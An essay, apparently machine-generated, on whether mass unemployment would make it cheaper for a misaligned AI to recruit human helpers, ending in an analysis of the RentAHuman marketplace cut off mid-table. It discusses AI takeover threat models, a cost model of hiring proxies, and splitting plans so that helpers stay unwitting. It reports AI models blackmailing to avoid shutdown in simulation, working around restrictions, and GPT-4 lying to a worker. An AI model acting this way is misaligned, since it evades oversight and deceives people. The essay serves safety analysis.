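# Unemployment, Gig Work and the Cost of Human Help for Misaligned AI

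## What the claim says and what goes into the cost of hiring people

An AI system that runs as software has no body and no legal identity, so it cannot collect a parcel or sign a lease in its own name. For tasks like these, it needs a machine that can do the job or a person willing to do it. This need matters to AI safety researchers because of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Most of the systems in question are AI agents, which take many steps with little human direction, such as sending messages or making payments.

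The claim is that if automation or an ordinary recession leaves many people with no work, or only a little insecure work, a misaligned AI looking for human help would find more people who say yes and would pay them less. This is because their outside option, the best alternative to accepting an offer, would be worse.

The claim has three versions, and any of them could be true without the others. In the pay version, a person who would have wanted $50 for an errand now accepts $30. In the numbers version, the pay stays at $50, but forty people answer the advertisement instead of ten. In the scrutiny version, the pay and the number of applicants stay the same, but the people who answer ask fewer questions about who is hiring them and why.

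The pay and numbers versions of the claim describe the same shift in labour supply, which brings more applicants when the hirer offers fixed pay and lower bids when workers bid for jobs. The scrutiny version is separate, and it may matter more if the AI system would lose far more from being discovered than from paying high wages.

### Earlier writing on unemployment and AI risk

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, have linked falling labour participation to AI risk before, but mostly through arguments that don't depend on AI systems hiring people. One argument is that long mass unemployment would drain public budgets and destabilize politics, leaving a government poorly prepared to respond when a dangerous AI system appeared. Another is that states and companies have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work,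 and would have less reason to do so once machines did that work.

Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, calls the two risks "basically the same issue", since both start from AI that can do everything better than humans. This gives them a common cause, but doesn't show that unemployment itself adds to the danger. The premise is also a problem for the recruitment claim, because an AI system that could do everything better, including physical work, would have little use for hired people, however cheap they had become.

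*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats mass unemployment as a social harm and describes a common view among AI researchers that AI able to do most cognitive work could quickly replace human labour, especially when combined with robotics. Robotics matters a lot for recruitment, because the claim is strongest when software has taken over much desk work but robots still cannot run errands.

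Wilkins's *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis* comes somewhat closer, because it discusses job loss as a condition for political violence. But that violence would come from an angry public, not from people an AI system had hired. Unrest could even work against a misaligned AI, if displaced workers became the political base for a ban on advanced AI research.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents can post paid tasks for people. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, examined how criminal law applies to such arrangements. Their arguments depend mainly on how easily software can reach workers and on what the workers know, and much less on how badly the workers need the money.

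### Slack, and who belongs to it

Labour market slack is labour that people would supply but employers are not using. It includes the unemployed, people who want more hours, and people who have stopped looking for work. The official US unemployment rate covers only jobless people who are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Alternative Measures of Labor Underutilization for States* gives wider measures of unemployment than the official rate, which averaged 4.2 per cent over the year to June 2025. Adding discouraged workers, who want a job and have looked within the past year but stopped because they believed there was none for them, raises the rate to 4.4 per cent. Also adding those who stopped looking for any other reason raises it to 5.1 per cent, and then adding people who work part time because they cannot get full-time hours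 raises it to 7.8 per cent. In Los Angeles County, the rate including all these groups was 11.5 per cent.

Most of the people who make up the gap between the narrow and wide measures of unemployment have jobs. In November 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 5.5 million Americans working part time for economic reasons, compared with 651,000 discouraged workers.

Falling labour participation is a poor substitute for any of these measures because it also reflects people retiring or returning to study. US unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent in November 2026, which Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes to workers leaving the labour force. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year, and participation slipped to 61.8 per cent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*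 (2026). Some of those people may still want work, but an economist Rainey quotes read the same report as a sign that the economy was at or very near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. Mass unemployment is still hypothetical, at least in the United States, but outside options can worsen without it. Hourly wages rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent.

Gig workers, who are paid by the task with no guarantee of another, can want more work without being counted in the headline unemployment rate. A courier who delivers for ten hours a week and wants forty counts as employed, but has thirty more hours available. Martín's *A GLOBAL ANALYSIS OF LABOUR UNDERUTILIZATION AS A COMPLEMENTARY METRICS TO NEETs* explains that the International Labour Organization's total for underused labour includes people in work who would like more *paid* hours. The word "paid"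 fits gig work well, since a courier can spend all day waiting for orders and earn for two hours of it. Such a worker can take on an hour-long errand without leaving a job, so the errand only has to be worth more to them than the free time it takes up.

For the same reason, it matters whether one counts underemployed people or the extra hours they want. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Underemployment and underutilisation* (2026) sets out measures of both. If a thousand people each want five more hours of work a week, those hours add up to only about 130 full-time jobs, but any of the thousand might take a one-hour errand.

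None of these measures counts gig workers who work full weeks for bad pay. The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity uses a much broader measure, which includes the jobless, people who want full-time work but cannot find it, and people earning poverty wages of up to $26,000 a year. By that definition, 24.8 per cent of American workers were "functionally unemployed" in November 2025. The figure is far too broad to measure idle labour, because it includes people who work all week, but it roughly counts people with poor alternatives, which is more relevant to the recruitment claim.

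An online hirer can also look abroad. People Matters cites a forecast for 2026 that puts global unemployment at 4.9 per cent and the number of people who want paid work but cannot get it at 408 million. For tasks that can be done from anywhere, that pool of workers already exists, whatever happens to American office jobs. The pool is far smaller for a task that needs somebody at a particular address.

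### What a person will accept, and what the person knows

The reservation wage is the lowest pay for which a person will accept a given task. Someone who can usually earn $20 an hour might want $20 for an hour's dull errand, but $200 if the errand looks like it could lead to arrest. The extra $180 is a risk premium, which is the pay a person demands on top of the ordinary wage for legal danger, physical danger or moral discomfort.

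Slack should lower the $20, because the alternative use of the hour is worth less. Its effect on the $180 is harder to predict. A person behind on the rent may give less weight to a remote danger, and a person without a job has none to lose if convicted. But someone with no savings would also struggle to pay a fine or a hospital bill, and might want more money for the same risk.

The size of the premium depends first on what the person knows. A proxy is a person who carries out a task for an AI system. A witting proxy knows whom or what purpose the task serves, and an unwitting one does not. Criminal law has long treated the unwitting kind as innocent agents. Krook recounts an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but did not convict the wife.

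An AI agent could produce the same ignorance by splitting a plan into separate tasks. In one of Krook's examples, different people buy a backpack, rent storage space and buy tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is lawful, and none of these people can see that they are helping to prepare an attack. Unwitting proxies like these ask for no risk premium, so unemployment can lower only their ordinary pay, which is already low for a small errand.

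A person who suspects something but prefers not to ask falls between the two kinds of proxy. The scrutiny version of the claim applies best to this person, since people who need work have a good reason not to ask. Not asking is risky for the worker, because Krook notes that a "don't ask questions" approach may count as wilful ignorance, which can supply the guilty mind that a conviction requires.

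### The cost of a completed task

The pieces fit into one expression:

**expected cost per completed task = (w + r + s + v) / q + pL**

| Symbol | Meaning | If the task is to collect a parcel |
|---|---|---|
| w | Ordinary pay | The usual courier's fee |
| r | Risk premium | What the courier adds for not knowing the contents |
| s | Search cost | Advertising, choosing an applicant, explaining the job |
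| v | Cost of checking the work | Getting a photograph of the parcel and examining it |
| q | Chance that one attempt succeeds | The courier turns up and comes away with the parcel |
| p | Chance that someone reports the scheme or the police catch someone | A clerk finds the pick-up odd and makes a call |
| L | Resulting loss | Closed accounts, lost money, perhaps shutdown of the AI system |

The formula divides by q because attempts can fail. If each attempt has the same chance q of success, the hirer pays for 1/q attempts on average, or two if the courier delivers half the time. The term pL is outside the fraction because p is the chance over all the attempts behind one completed task.

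All this assumes that the hirer pays for each attempt. A hirer who pays only for success spends w + r only once, so the cost becomes w + r + (s + v)/q + pL. A dishonest hirer can spend even less by not paying for completed work. One of the researchers on the Mehta and Deshkumar study applied for a task on RentAHuman, followed an Instagram page as the task required and sent a screenshot as proof. The hirer never accepted the application or paid.

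Ordinary pay is the term that slack most plainly lowers. Estimating how far it falls requires wage data, but any fall reduces the bracket only in proportion to pay's share of it. If pay makes up half of the bracket, a 10 per cent cut in pay takes 5 per cent off the bracket. By comparison, raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the cost by a sixth.

Unemployment could also lower search cost, since more applicants mean a shorter wait, but some tasks already draw plenty of applicants. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the median task on RentAHuman in February 2026 offered $25 and drew 29 applications, without mass unemployment. A thirtieth would save little time and add one more application to read. Unemployment also doesn't reduce the time spent explaining the task. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a "significant overhead" in getting even a human freelancer up to speed on what a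 client wants, and an unemployed person needs the same briefing as anyone else.

Fewer people might also accept work from an AI system than from a human offering the same pay. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that humans would, or told nothing. Being matched by an AI system differs from working for one, so the figure does not apply directly. But it suggests that an AI system has a reason to conceal what it is, and workers on RentAHuman had no reliable way to tell whether they were dealing with one.

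Slack in the labor market leaves the cost of checking work roughly unchanged, unless need tempts more people to fake proof that they did it. Slack could raise or lower the chance of success. A hirer with more applicants can choose better people, but some people desperate for money will apply for work they cannot do.

It is harder to tell whether unemployment raises or lowers the chance of exposure than it is for the other parts of the cost, and exposure may matter most. People who need the money may keep quiet about an odd request, but more applicants means more people see it. Suppose each applicant sees enough to become suspicious and independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the request. The chance of at least one report is just under 10 per cent with ten applicants and about 25 per cent with 29. Bland wording that hides the purpose would lower these chances, and a reward for informants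 would raise them, perhaps most among people short of money.

Slack does not change L, which can be very large for a misaligned AI if exposure ends in shutdown. If the loss is equivalent to $1 million, an increase in p of one in ten thousand adds $100 to the expected cost, four times the median pay on RentAHuman. The pay version of the claim then hardly matters, and whether unemployment helps the AI system depends on the scrutiny version.

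These savings help only a system that can pay. Krook points out that an AI agent can hire through ordinary freelance sites only once a user has given it card details or login credentials, and unemployment doesn't give it either. A misaligned AI would have to misuse money entrusted to it, or earn or steal some. Cheap labour would make little difference if it had too little money to afford even cheap errands, or enough to pay the going rate in a boom.

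## How AI threat models use human helpers

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. The best-known threat models of AI taking power from people mostly assume an AI system with plenty of money. The AI makes some use of human helpers, but none of these models depends on the helpers being out of work.

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, imagines AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tell the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control and takes over the world. They present the story as an illustration of how the future could go, and expect any exact guess to be wrong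 (*Why did you pick this setup?*, in the book's online supplement).

AI 2027 is a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. *Introducing AI 2027* describes AI agents greatly speeding up AI research in 2027, superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) arriving by early 2028, and machines doing most of the economy's work by about 2029.

| Threat model | Work left for people | How many people | What wins them over | Part that unemployment plays |
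|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Renting property and servers, making purchases | A few at first | Deception, threats, money, promises of good treatment later | None; he treats it as a separate worry |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Whatever Sable cannot do through a computer | No particular number | Payment, bribery, scams, persuasion | None; the story starts in the near future |
| AI 2027 | Approving the AI's plans, later building factories | Senior officials, later a large workforce | Useful advice, later very high pay | Supplies builders but doesn't make them cheap |

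METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published another threat model in 2024, on "rogue replication". In this scenario, copies of an AI system run outside anyone's control, earn or steal money, and spend it on computing power for more copies. Nearly all of this happens online, so human helpers have less to do than in the other three threat models.

### Few helpers and plenty of money

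In Karnofsky's account, AI systems need human allies to rent or buy them property of their own, because humans could otherwise switch off the data centres. Even these tasks may not require a person. Karnofsky points out that customers can usually rent server time remotely, and that an AI system could sign a contract digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

He also describes a version in which people limit human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers. A single system then starts with "a few human allies", who end up running a huge number of copies. Wages hardly matter when there are so few people to pay. If a plan needed ten people at $200,000 each, a recession that cut their pay by a tenth would save $200,000 out of $2 million.

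An AI system might get the full $2 million without much trouble. *Book Review*, a mostly sympathetic summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the example of Truth Terminal, a chatbot persona with 250,000 Twitter followers and a crypto wallet nominally worth $51 million, about 25 times the amount needed. However, the persona's human creator runs the account.

Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, has many ways of gaining influence. Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis* lists social media, scams, remote work, bribery, lobbying and criminal networks. At many points Sable tries several tactics and one works, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't much care which one. A reader can therefore find one step silly and still accept the story. Having so many options also means that unemployment would help Sable little, because cheaper labour would improve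 only one of them.

AI 2027 is the only one of these stories with a large human workforce. In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where superintelligent AI directs people in building robot factories. AI has taken many people's jobs by then, and displaced workers flock to the zones. Mass unemployment supplies a misaligned AI with labour in this story, which largely fits the numbers version of the recruitment claim.

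The other two versions do badly, though. Pay in the zones is very high, presumably because the AI can use builders faster than it can replace them. Governments are also generous to people without work. The workers have no reason to ask awkward questions, since the government has approved the project and everyone knows an AI is directing it.

Karnofsky mentions mass unemployment and unrest among several real concerns that he ranks below AI systems cooperating to defeat humanity. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, treats job losses as an obstacle to the AI in the story of Sable. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes assume society will sleepwalk into superintelligence, when visible disruptions such as job losses could alarm the public and lead governments to act. They reply in the online supplement that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding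 to shocks". Neither side has shown much evidence, but if Kraus is right, the layoffs that made helpers cheaper would also make governments more watchful.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) look more closely at how attackers hire helpers. They start from the premise that attackers have had to find accomplices through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts, which is slow and limits how much they can do. They worry that marketplaces where software can hire people remove this obstacle. That would make helpers easier to recruit at any level of unemployment.

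### Job loss with nobody recruited

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives job loss a far larger part, in an argument that doesn't involve an AI recruiting people. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately control them, through voting, strikes and choices about what to buy, and partly because these systems have always run on human work. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending, which mostly comes out of wages, makes up about 70 per cent.

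If AI does the work more cheaply, most of the money no longer goes to workers. Unless governments redistribute it, people lose influence as customers as well as employees. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind firms that don't, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. This can happen without any AI system plotting it. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* makes a similar argument under the name "Intelligence Curse", comparing the situation to oil-rich states that can stay in power without investing in their people.

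The recruitment claim holds only if human labour is still useful to an AI system. A hired helper has something the system needs, and can refuse, ask for more money or go to the police. Gradual disempowerment is dangerous because people lose that kind of leverage.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, and neither is ideal for an AI trying to recruit human helpers. In "relative disempowerment", people keep comfortable incomes from investments, government payments or a basic income while their influence over the economy shrinks. Hardly anyone has a job, but a person living well on a basic income might want more money for an unpleasant errand than a badly paid courier does today. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. People would then accept almost any offer, but they would get few because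 the economy would no longer depend on their work. Unemployment helps an AI recruiter most between these two outcomes, when people are poor but their work is still useful.

AI labour could also replace reluctant humans directly. Kulveit and colleagues observe that people now restrain harmful industries partly by choosing to work elsewhere, and that these industries could easily hire competent AI workers instead. The risk premium in the cost formula then disappears because no person demands it.

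Grace treats unemployment as the most visible part of a wider loss. People get what they want through salaries, investments, alliances, persuasion and politics. She finds it implausible that AI could make people unemployable while they still did well at political strategy and persuasion, so she expects them to lose all these means together. She acknowledges that AI could cause unemployment without extinction if it cared about people in the right way, and that an extremely capable AI could exterminate people who still had jobs.

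In Grace's argument, unemployment is a symptom of the danger, whereas in the recruitment claim it is a cause. If a government guaranteed every displaced worker a desk job at a good wage, an AI system would find it harder to recruit them, because they would have more to lose and less need of the money. On Grace's view, the danger would hardly change, since AI would still be better than people at investing, persuasion and politics.

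### Help that wages don't buy

An AI system could get human help through persuasion, attachment, ideology, blackmail or control of an existing organisation, and unemployment affects these routes differently.

In AI 2027, the AI persuades people mostly by giving good advice. Senior officials come to rely on it as an adviser, and it slants some of what it tells them and brokers favours between them. According to AI 2027, the story would work even if the AI were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. These officials are useful to the AI because of the jobs they hold, as a laboratory technician with a key or an engineer with a password would be. Mass layoffs would give an AI system more people to run errands but leave fewer insiders for it to influence.

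Blackmail also tends to work on people with something to lose, so an executive makes a better target than someone who has already lost their job, salary and access. Conduction's *This Is Going to Hurt*, a company blog post, describes an experiment in which Anthropic placed sixteen leading models from different developers in a simulated company and threatened them with shutdown. Claude Opus 4, with access to the company's email, discovered an executive's affair and threatened to reveal it unless the company cancelled the shutdown. Other models also turned to blackmail or corporate espionage. In a 2026 follow-up, the failures included coaching a person to leak secrets, which is closer to recruitment than to blackmail. All of this happened in simulation, and according to the post, no real cases are known.

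Some people have worked for chatbot personas without pay. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, collected accounts of people, many of them users of OpenAI's GPT-4o, who came to believe that a conscious persona had emerged in their chats. They posted the persona's manifestos on Reddit and elsewhere, along with prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Lopez lists heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism among the traits that seemed to make people susceptible. Money trouble is not on the list, although people without work have more time for long conversations. The evidence is a collection of online posts, so it can't show how common the pattern was or whether the chatbots had a goal in writing such messages.

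People who are attached to a model can help it without any prompting from it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users campaigned for its return, and the company restored it for paying customers within days.

Some people might knowingly help a misaligned AI for ideological reasons. *Book Review* lists the view that human extinction or AI takeover would be good among the arguments people make for building superintelligence. Karnofsky describes a milder version as a common objection he hears, that AI systems have rights too and their victory might be fine. Someone who believes this may not ask for extra pay to cover the risk, and might even pay to take part. A recession does not produce such people, but it could give them more free time.

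An AI system in charge of a company or a state would not need to recruit in secret, because the organisation already has staff and a payroll. Karnofsky considers threats against chief executives and political leaders for this reason. A slack labour market would make new staff cheaper for such a system, as for any employer, but it might help more by making existing staff afraid to leave. An employee who notices something odd has a stronger reason to keep quiet when other jobs are scarce, so the claim that slack reduces scrutiny may apply better to a company's employees than to strangers hired for an afternoon.

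### Robots and the interval before them

All of this assumes that the AI system still needs people for physical work, but robots could end that need before mass unemployment begins. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that people can already drive cars, operate factories and perform surgery remotely, and that general AI could do the same if it had suitable machinery. A system with robots where it needs them has no reason to hire a courier, who might arrive late or report it to the police. *Book Review* describes Yudkowsky and Soares as expecting superintelligence to find better substitutes for people.

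The usual reply is that software spreads faster than machines. A company can give a new model to all its office staff in a week, but somebody has to build each robot, and first the factory to make it. That would leave a period when many office workers had lost their jobs and an AI system still needed people to do physical work.

AI 2027 supports the part of this reply about robots arriving late, but not the part about unemployment. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world, because the intelligence explosion has avoided most physical bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build factories. Unemployment is also late in this scenario, since AI companies may not even have released their best models to customers. The system would therefore need human help most while nearly everyone still had a job.

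Even in scenarios where AI takes office jobs while it still needs human helpers, that period could be short. In AI 2027, about a year passes between superintelligence and an economy that machines mostly run, and factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Many people who lose office jobs could live for that long on redundancy pay, savings or a partner's income. Their alternatives to working for an AI would get worse only as that money ran out, and by then robots might be doing the errands.

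The recruitment claim fits better with slower AI progress. In one alternative opening that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, AI spreads gradually through the economy without a sudden breakthrough, and people patch its faults as they appear, until one ordinary day coordinated AI systems become able to push humans aside. Years could then pass between the loss of office work and the arrival of capable robots, long enough for savings to run out and for gig work to become many people's main income.

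### What AI agents had done by late 2026

AI agents have gone beyond their instructions. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers actions its Claude models took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

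In one of these incidents, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune reported. The tip ended up as spam. If a detective had followed it up, an AI system would have got hours of free skilled labour from someone with a secure job.

Such incidents don't show that the agents had aims of their own. Scientific American quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, on agents that people built to find software flaws and placed in faulty or deliberately permissive settings: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind an incident, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. An agent with a broad goal and a payment card could likewise hire someone for an errand its user would never have approved, without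 having any goal beyond the one it was given.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes an early precedent from a test before the model's release in 2023. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a visual impairment, and the worker helped. Researchers had given GPT-4 the task, so the scheme was not its own. A worker who needed the money more might not have asked, but a simple lie was enough to persuade one who did. If lies work that well, an AI system gains less from finding people who don't ask.

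There is no publicly known case of an AI system recruiting people for aims of its own. AI agents have hired people through RentAHuman and as managers in trials by the company Andon Labs, but nobody has shown that the agents were pursuing anything other than the work people gave them. The less likely such a case is to come to light, the less reassuring this is. Philadelphia's police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report the false tip, even though it was sent to the police. A $25 errand that looked like any other would be much easier to miss.

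## RentAHuman: a marketplace where AI agents post jobs

RentAHuman is probably the best-documented attempt to build a labour market for AI agents. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo and co-founder Patricia Tani launched it in early February 2026 after a day and a half of vibe-coding (telling an AI what code to write), according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*.

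A person who wants work creates a profile with their skills, location and hourly rate. A hirer can book someone from the profiles or post a bounty, which is a task with a stated payment and number of places for workers. People apply, the hirer picks someone, and the worker does the job and sends proof, such as a photograph. The site holds the hirer's money in escrow and releases it only when the hirer approves the work. In the early months, workers received their payment in cryptocurrency.

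People can do all of this through the website. Software can do it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. An agent can search for workers by skill, place and price, book one and track the job. RentAHuman's home page gives hirers the option to choose a worker themselves or "let your AI agent make the match". In theory, automated search and booking remove most of the search cost in the formula for an agent with money.

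### Many profiles, few jobs

More than 130 people signed up on the first night, and Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. Wilkins reported in *Boss Moves* that the site listed over 470,000 people by mid-February, and Mehta and Deshkumar give 539,000 about two weeks after the launch. Jurist's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives a figure of 776,000 for July. RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles in December, so about two thirds of them date from the first few weeks, and growth had nearly stopped by the summer.

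All of these numbers come from the company, and outside checks cast doubt on them. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed over 70,000 workers, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher, found the site's internal data unprotected in February and downloaded 500,000 profiles. More than 400,000 were duplicates, and two thirds of the rest had no skills or other details filled in. The German newspaper Die Zeit included Helm's findings in an investigation, and Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) summarises that investigation. Artificial Studio uses the story to advertise its AI tools, so its summary calls for some caution.

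PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* reports a second leak, which gives a rough check on the number of workers. A badly configured database exposed 187,714 email addresses in March, about a third of the number of workers the site had claimed a few weeks earlier but well above what Helm's count would suggest. Even by Helm's count, about 30,000 people would have had usable profiles, which is a lot for a site with a few hundred tasks.

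There is much less evidence of paid work. WIRED reporter Reece Rogers earned nothing in two days on the site, as he describes in *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), republished by Ars Technica. He offered himself for $5 an hour, but no bot contacted him, and he then applied for jobs. One offered $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, and he never heard back. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI start-up. When Rogers hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. His last attempt, a job putting up Valentine's Day flyers, was also an advertisement for an AI company, and it fell through.

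Every profile Helm downloaded showed zero "total bookings". That doesn't quite prove that nobody had worked, because the site handles bounties separately from direct bookings. Within weeks there were public examples of completed jobs, most of them stunts. According to Futurism's *Liberation Day*, the typical job had become holding a sign in public. One man stood at Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing with a poster announcing that an AI had hired him.

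By October there was better evidence that some workers got paid. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a person in Budapest who earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site, paid the money. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, with no reason given in the listing.

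The company has made larger claims. In *RentAHuman*, its profile on the start-up investor Y Combinator's site, Liteplo claims that the three-person company reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. The profile also mentions data collection for robotics companies and an AI-managed laundromat. But the revenue is weak evidence of completed jobs, because the site also charged workers. Some of the users Helm contacted had paid $10 a month for a "verification" that was supposed to make agents notice them, and 2,000 subscriptions at that price would bring in $20,000 a month. There seems to be no public count of completed, paid jobs for any period.

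### The 303 bounties

The most detailed numbers come from Mehta and Deshkumar, who downloaded every bounty publicly visible on 20 February 2026. The 303 bounties had been posted over two weeks and offered 12,049 places in total. RentAHuman's home page displayed the number of places as its "total bounties", which made the market look forty times as large as it was.

Two bounties offered about a million dollars as a joke. The rest offered between $1 and $1,000 per worker. The median was $25, and more than a third offered less than $10. One bounty drew 7,815 applications, while the median was 29.

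Very few applicants were hired. Mehta and Deshkumar put the fill rate, the share of offered places for which a hirer engaged a worker, at 0.8 per cent. This somewhat exaggerates the failure, because a few social-media campaigns offered hundreds of places at about a dollar each, and one unfilled campaign outweighs hundreds of filled errands. Counting bounties rather than places is fairer. Hirers had assigned 39 bounties to workers, partly filled 9 and marked 37 as completed, but 35 of those 37 had no worker on record. That leaves about 50 bounties, or one in six, for which a hirer seems to have engaged anybody.

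Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many hirers took the work and disappeared, since a worker could do the job and send proof while still an applicant. That happened in their own trial with the Instagram page. One trial is weak evidence, though, and the record could look the same if a hirer gave up on a task or settled with a worker outside the site.

The paper also contradicts itself in several places:

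- The text gives 50,953 applications in total and a table gives 29,953. The lower figure is probably right, because the numbers for the separate channels add up to it. The matching last three digits suggest a typing error.
- The text describes 295 of the 303 bounties as at least partly filled. The breakdown that follows shows that 295 is a number of places. That would make the fill rate 2.4 per cent, three times the published one.
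- The 14 tasks that required somebody to be physically present appear as 8.3 per cent of the total, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6 per cent. It is 8.3 per cent of the 168 bounties that were still open, which may be where the figure came from.

Even taking the lower number of applications and the higher number of filled places, there were about 100 applications for every place that a hirer filled. One person can send many applications, so this does not mean 100 people per job, but there is no sign of a shortage of willing workers.

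### Who was doing the hiring

Ninety-nine of the bounties, or 32.7 per cent, arrived through software channels, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The site's server records the channel according to how the poster logged in, so a poster can't easily fake it. But the channel doesn't show whether a person or an AI decided to post the task. A person can write a short script that sends bounties through the API, or can approve each step that an agent takes through MCP. The count can also miss automated posts, because a program that controls an ordinary web browser looks like a person using the website. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore treat the 32.7 per cent as a minimum for automated posting, though it isn't a minimum for posting by autonomous AI.

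The posts themselves also showed signs of automation. The typical gap between software-posted bounties was four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes for those posted through the website. One account posted 20 bounties with a typical gap of 28 seconds. A listing from another system gave workers an address for their results that works only on the poster's own computer, which suggests nobody read the listing before it went out. These are good reasons to think that software wrote or at least sent the posts, but a simple script could produce most of the same patterns. Five accounts posted 49 of the 99 bounties. After the first week, the software channels' share of new posts fell to about a quarter.

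Even if an AI model wrote a listing and chose the worker, it may have been serving someone else's purpose. Krook describes the site as a pyramid in which users give tasks to agents, which pass them down to workers. Jurist likewise describes the typical agent as working for a company or developer.

Mehta and Deshkumar worry about three kinds of hirer: people who use automation for abuse, attackers who hijack somebody else's agent by planting instructions for it, and misaligned AI. They found direct evidence of the first and none of the second. They call the third "partially observed", which seems to overstate the evidence, since the agents in both their examples may have been doing just what their users asked. One, an account named "Cursor Agent", was apparently an assistant inside a code editor and posted seven software and design tasks. The other posted a task to bring a cold drink to a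 man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. The code editor example is more interesting, because a programmer could plausibly fail to notice that an assistant had started hiring people.

Workers could not tell whether a bounty came from a human or an AI. The site labelled the poster as "human" on 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 from software channels. Display names didn't help, since the account with the 28-second gaps appeared as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times. People also mistook humans for AI. Newspapers had reported that a bot named Memeothy was hiring people through the site. According to Artificial Studio's summary of the Die Zeit investigation, three people who had claimed that the bot hired them admitted they had approached it themselves, and the deals took place in private messages on X. The bot took more than a week to answer the newspaper,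 which suggests that a person was writing the replies.

Later data suggest that real agents remained a minority. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May and kept the 779 that advertised a task. Of these, 676 were labelled "human", 72 were labelled as an agent or bot, and 31 were labelled "other". The 72 came from only 20 display names, and outsiders can't verify any of the labels. In October, Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that "most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents."

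Only about half of the 779 tasks required action in the physical world. The share was 75 per cent among listings with an agent or bot label and 45 per cent among those with a human label. This difference is consistent with agents mainly hiring people for things software can't do, but with so few posters, it could easily reflect the habits of two or three of them.

In February, a misaligned AI that wanted to pass as a person could have kept the default label. It might not have needed to pass as one, though, because an AI employer with a strange request is unlikely to alarm anyone on a site whose selling point is that AI hires people.

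### Abuse and a simple filter

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 bounties separately, then compared notes and sorted those that looked like abuse into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Bounties | Median pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 |
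| Solicitation of one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 |

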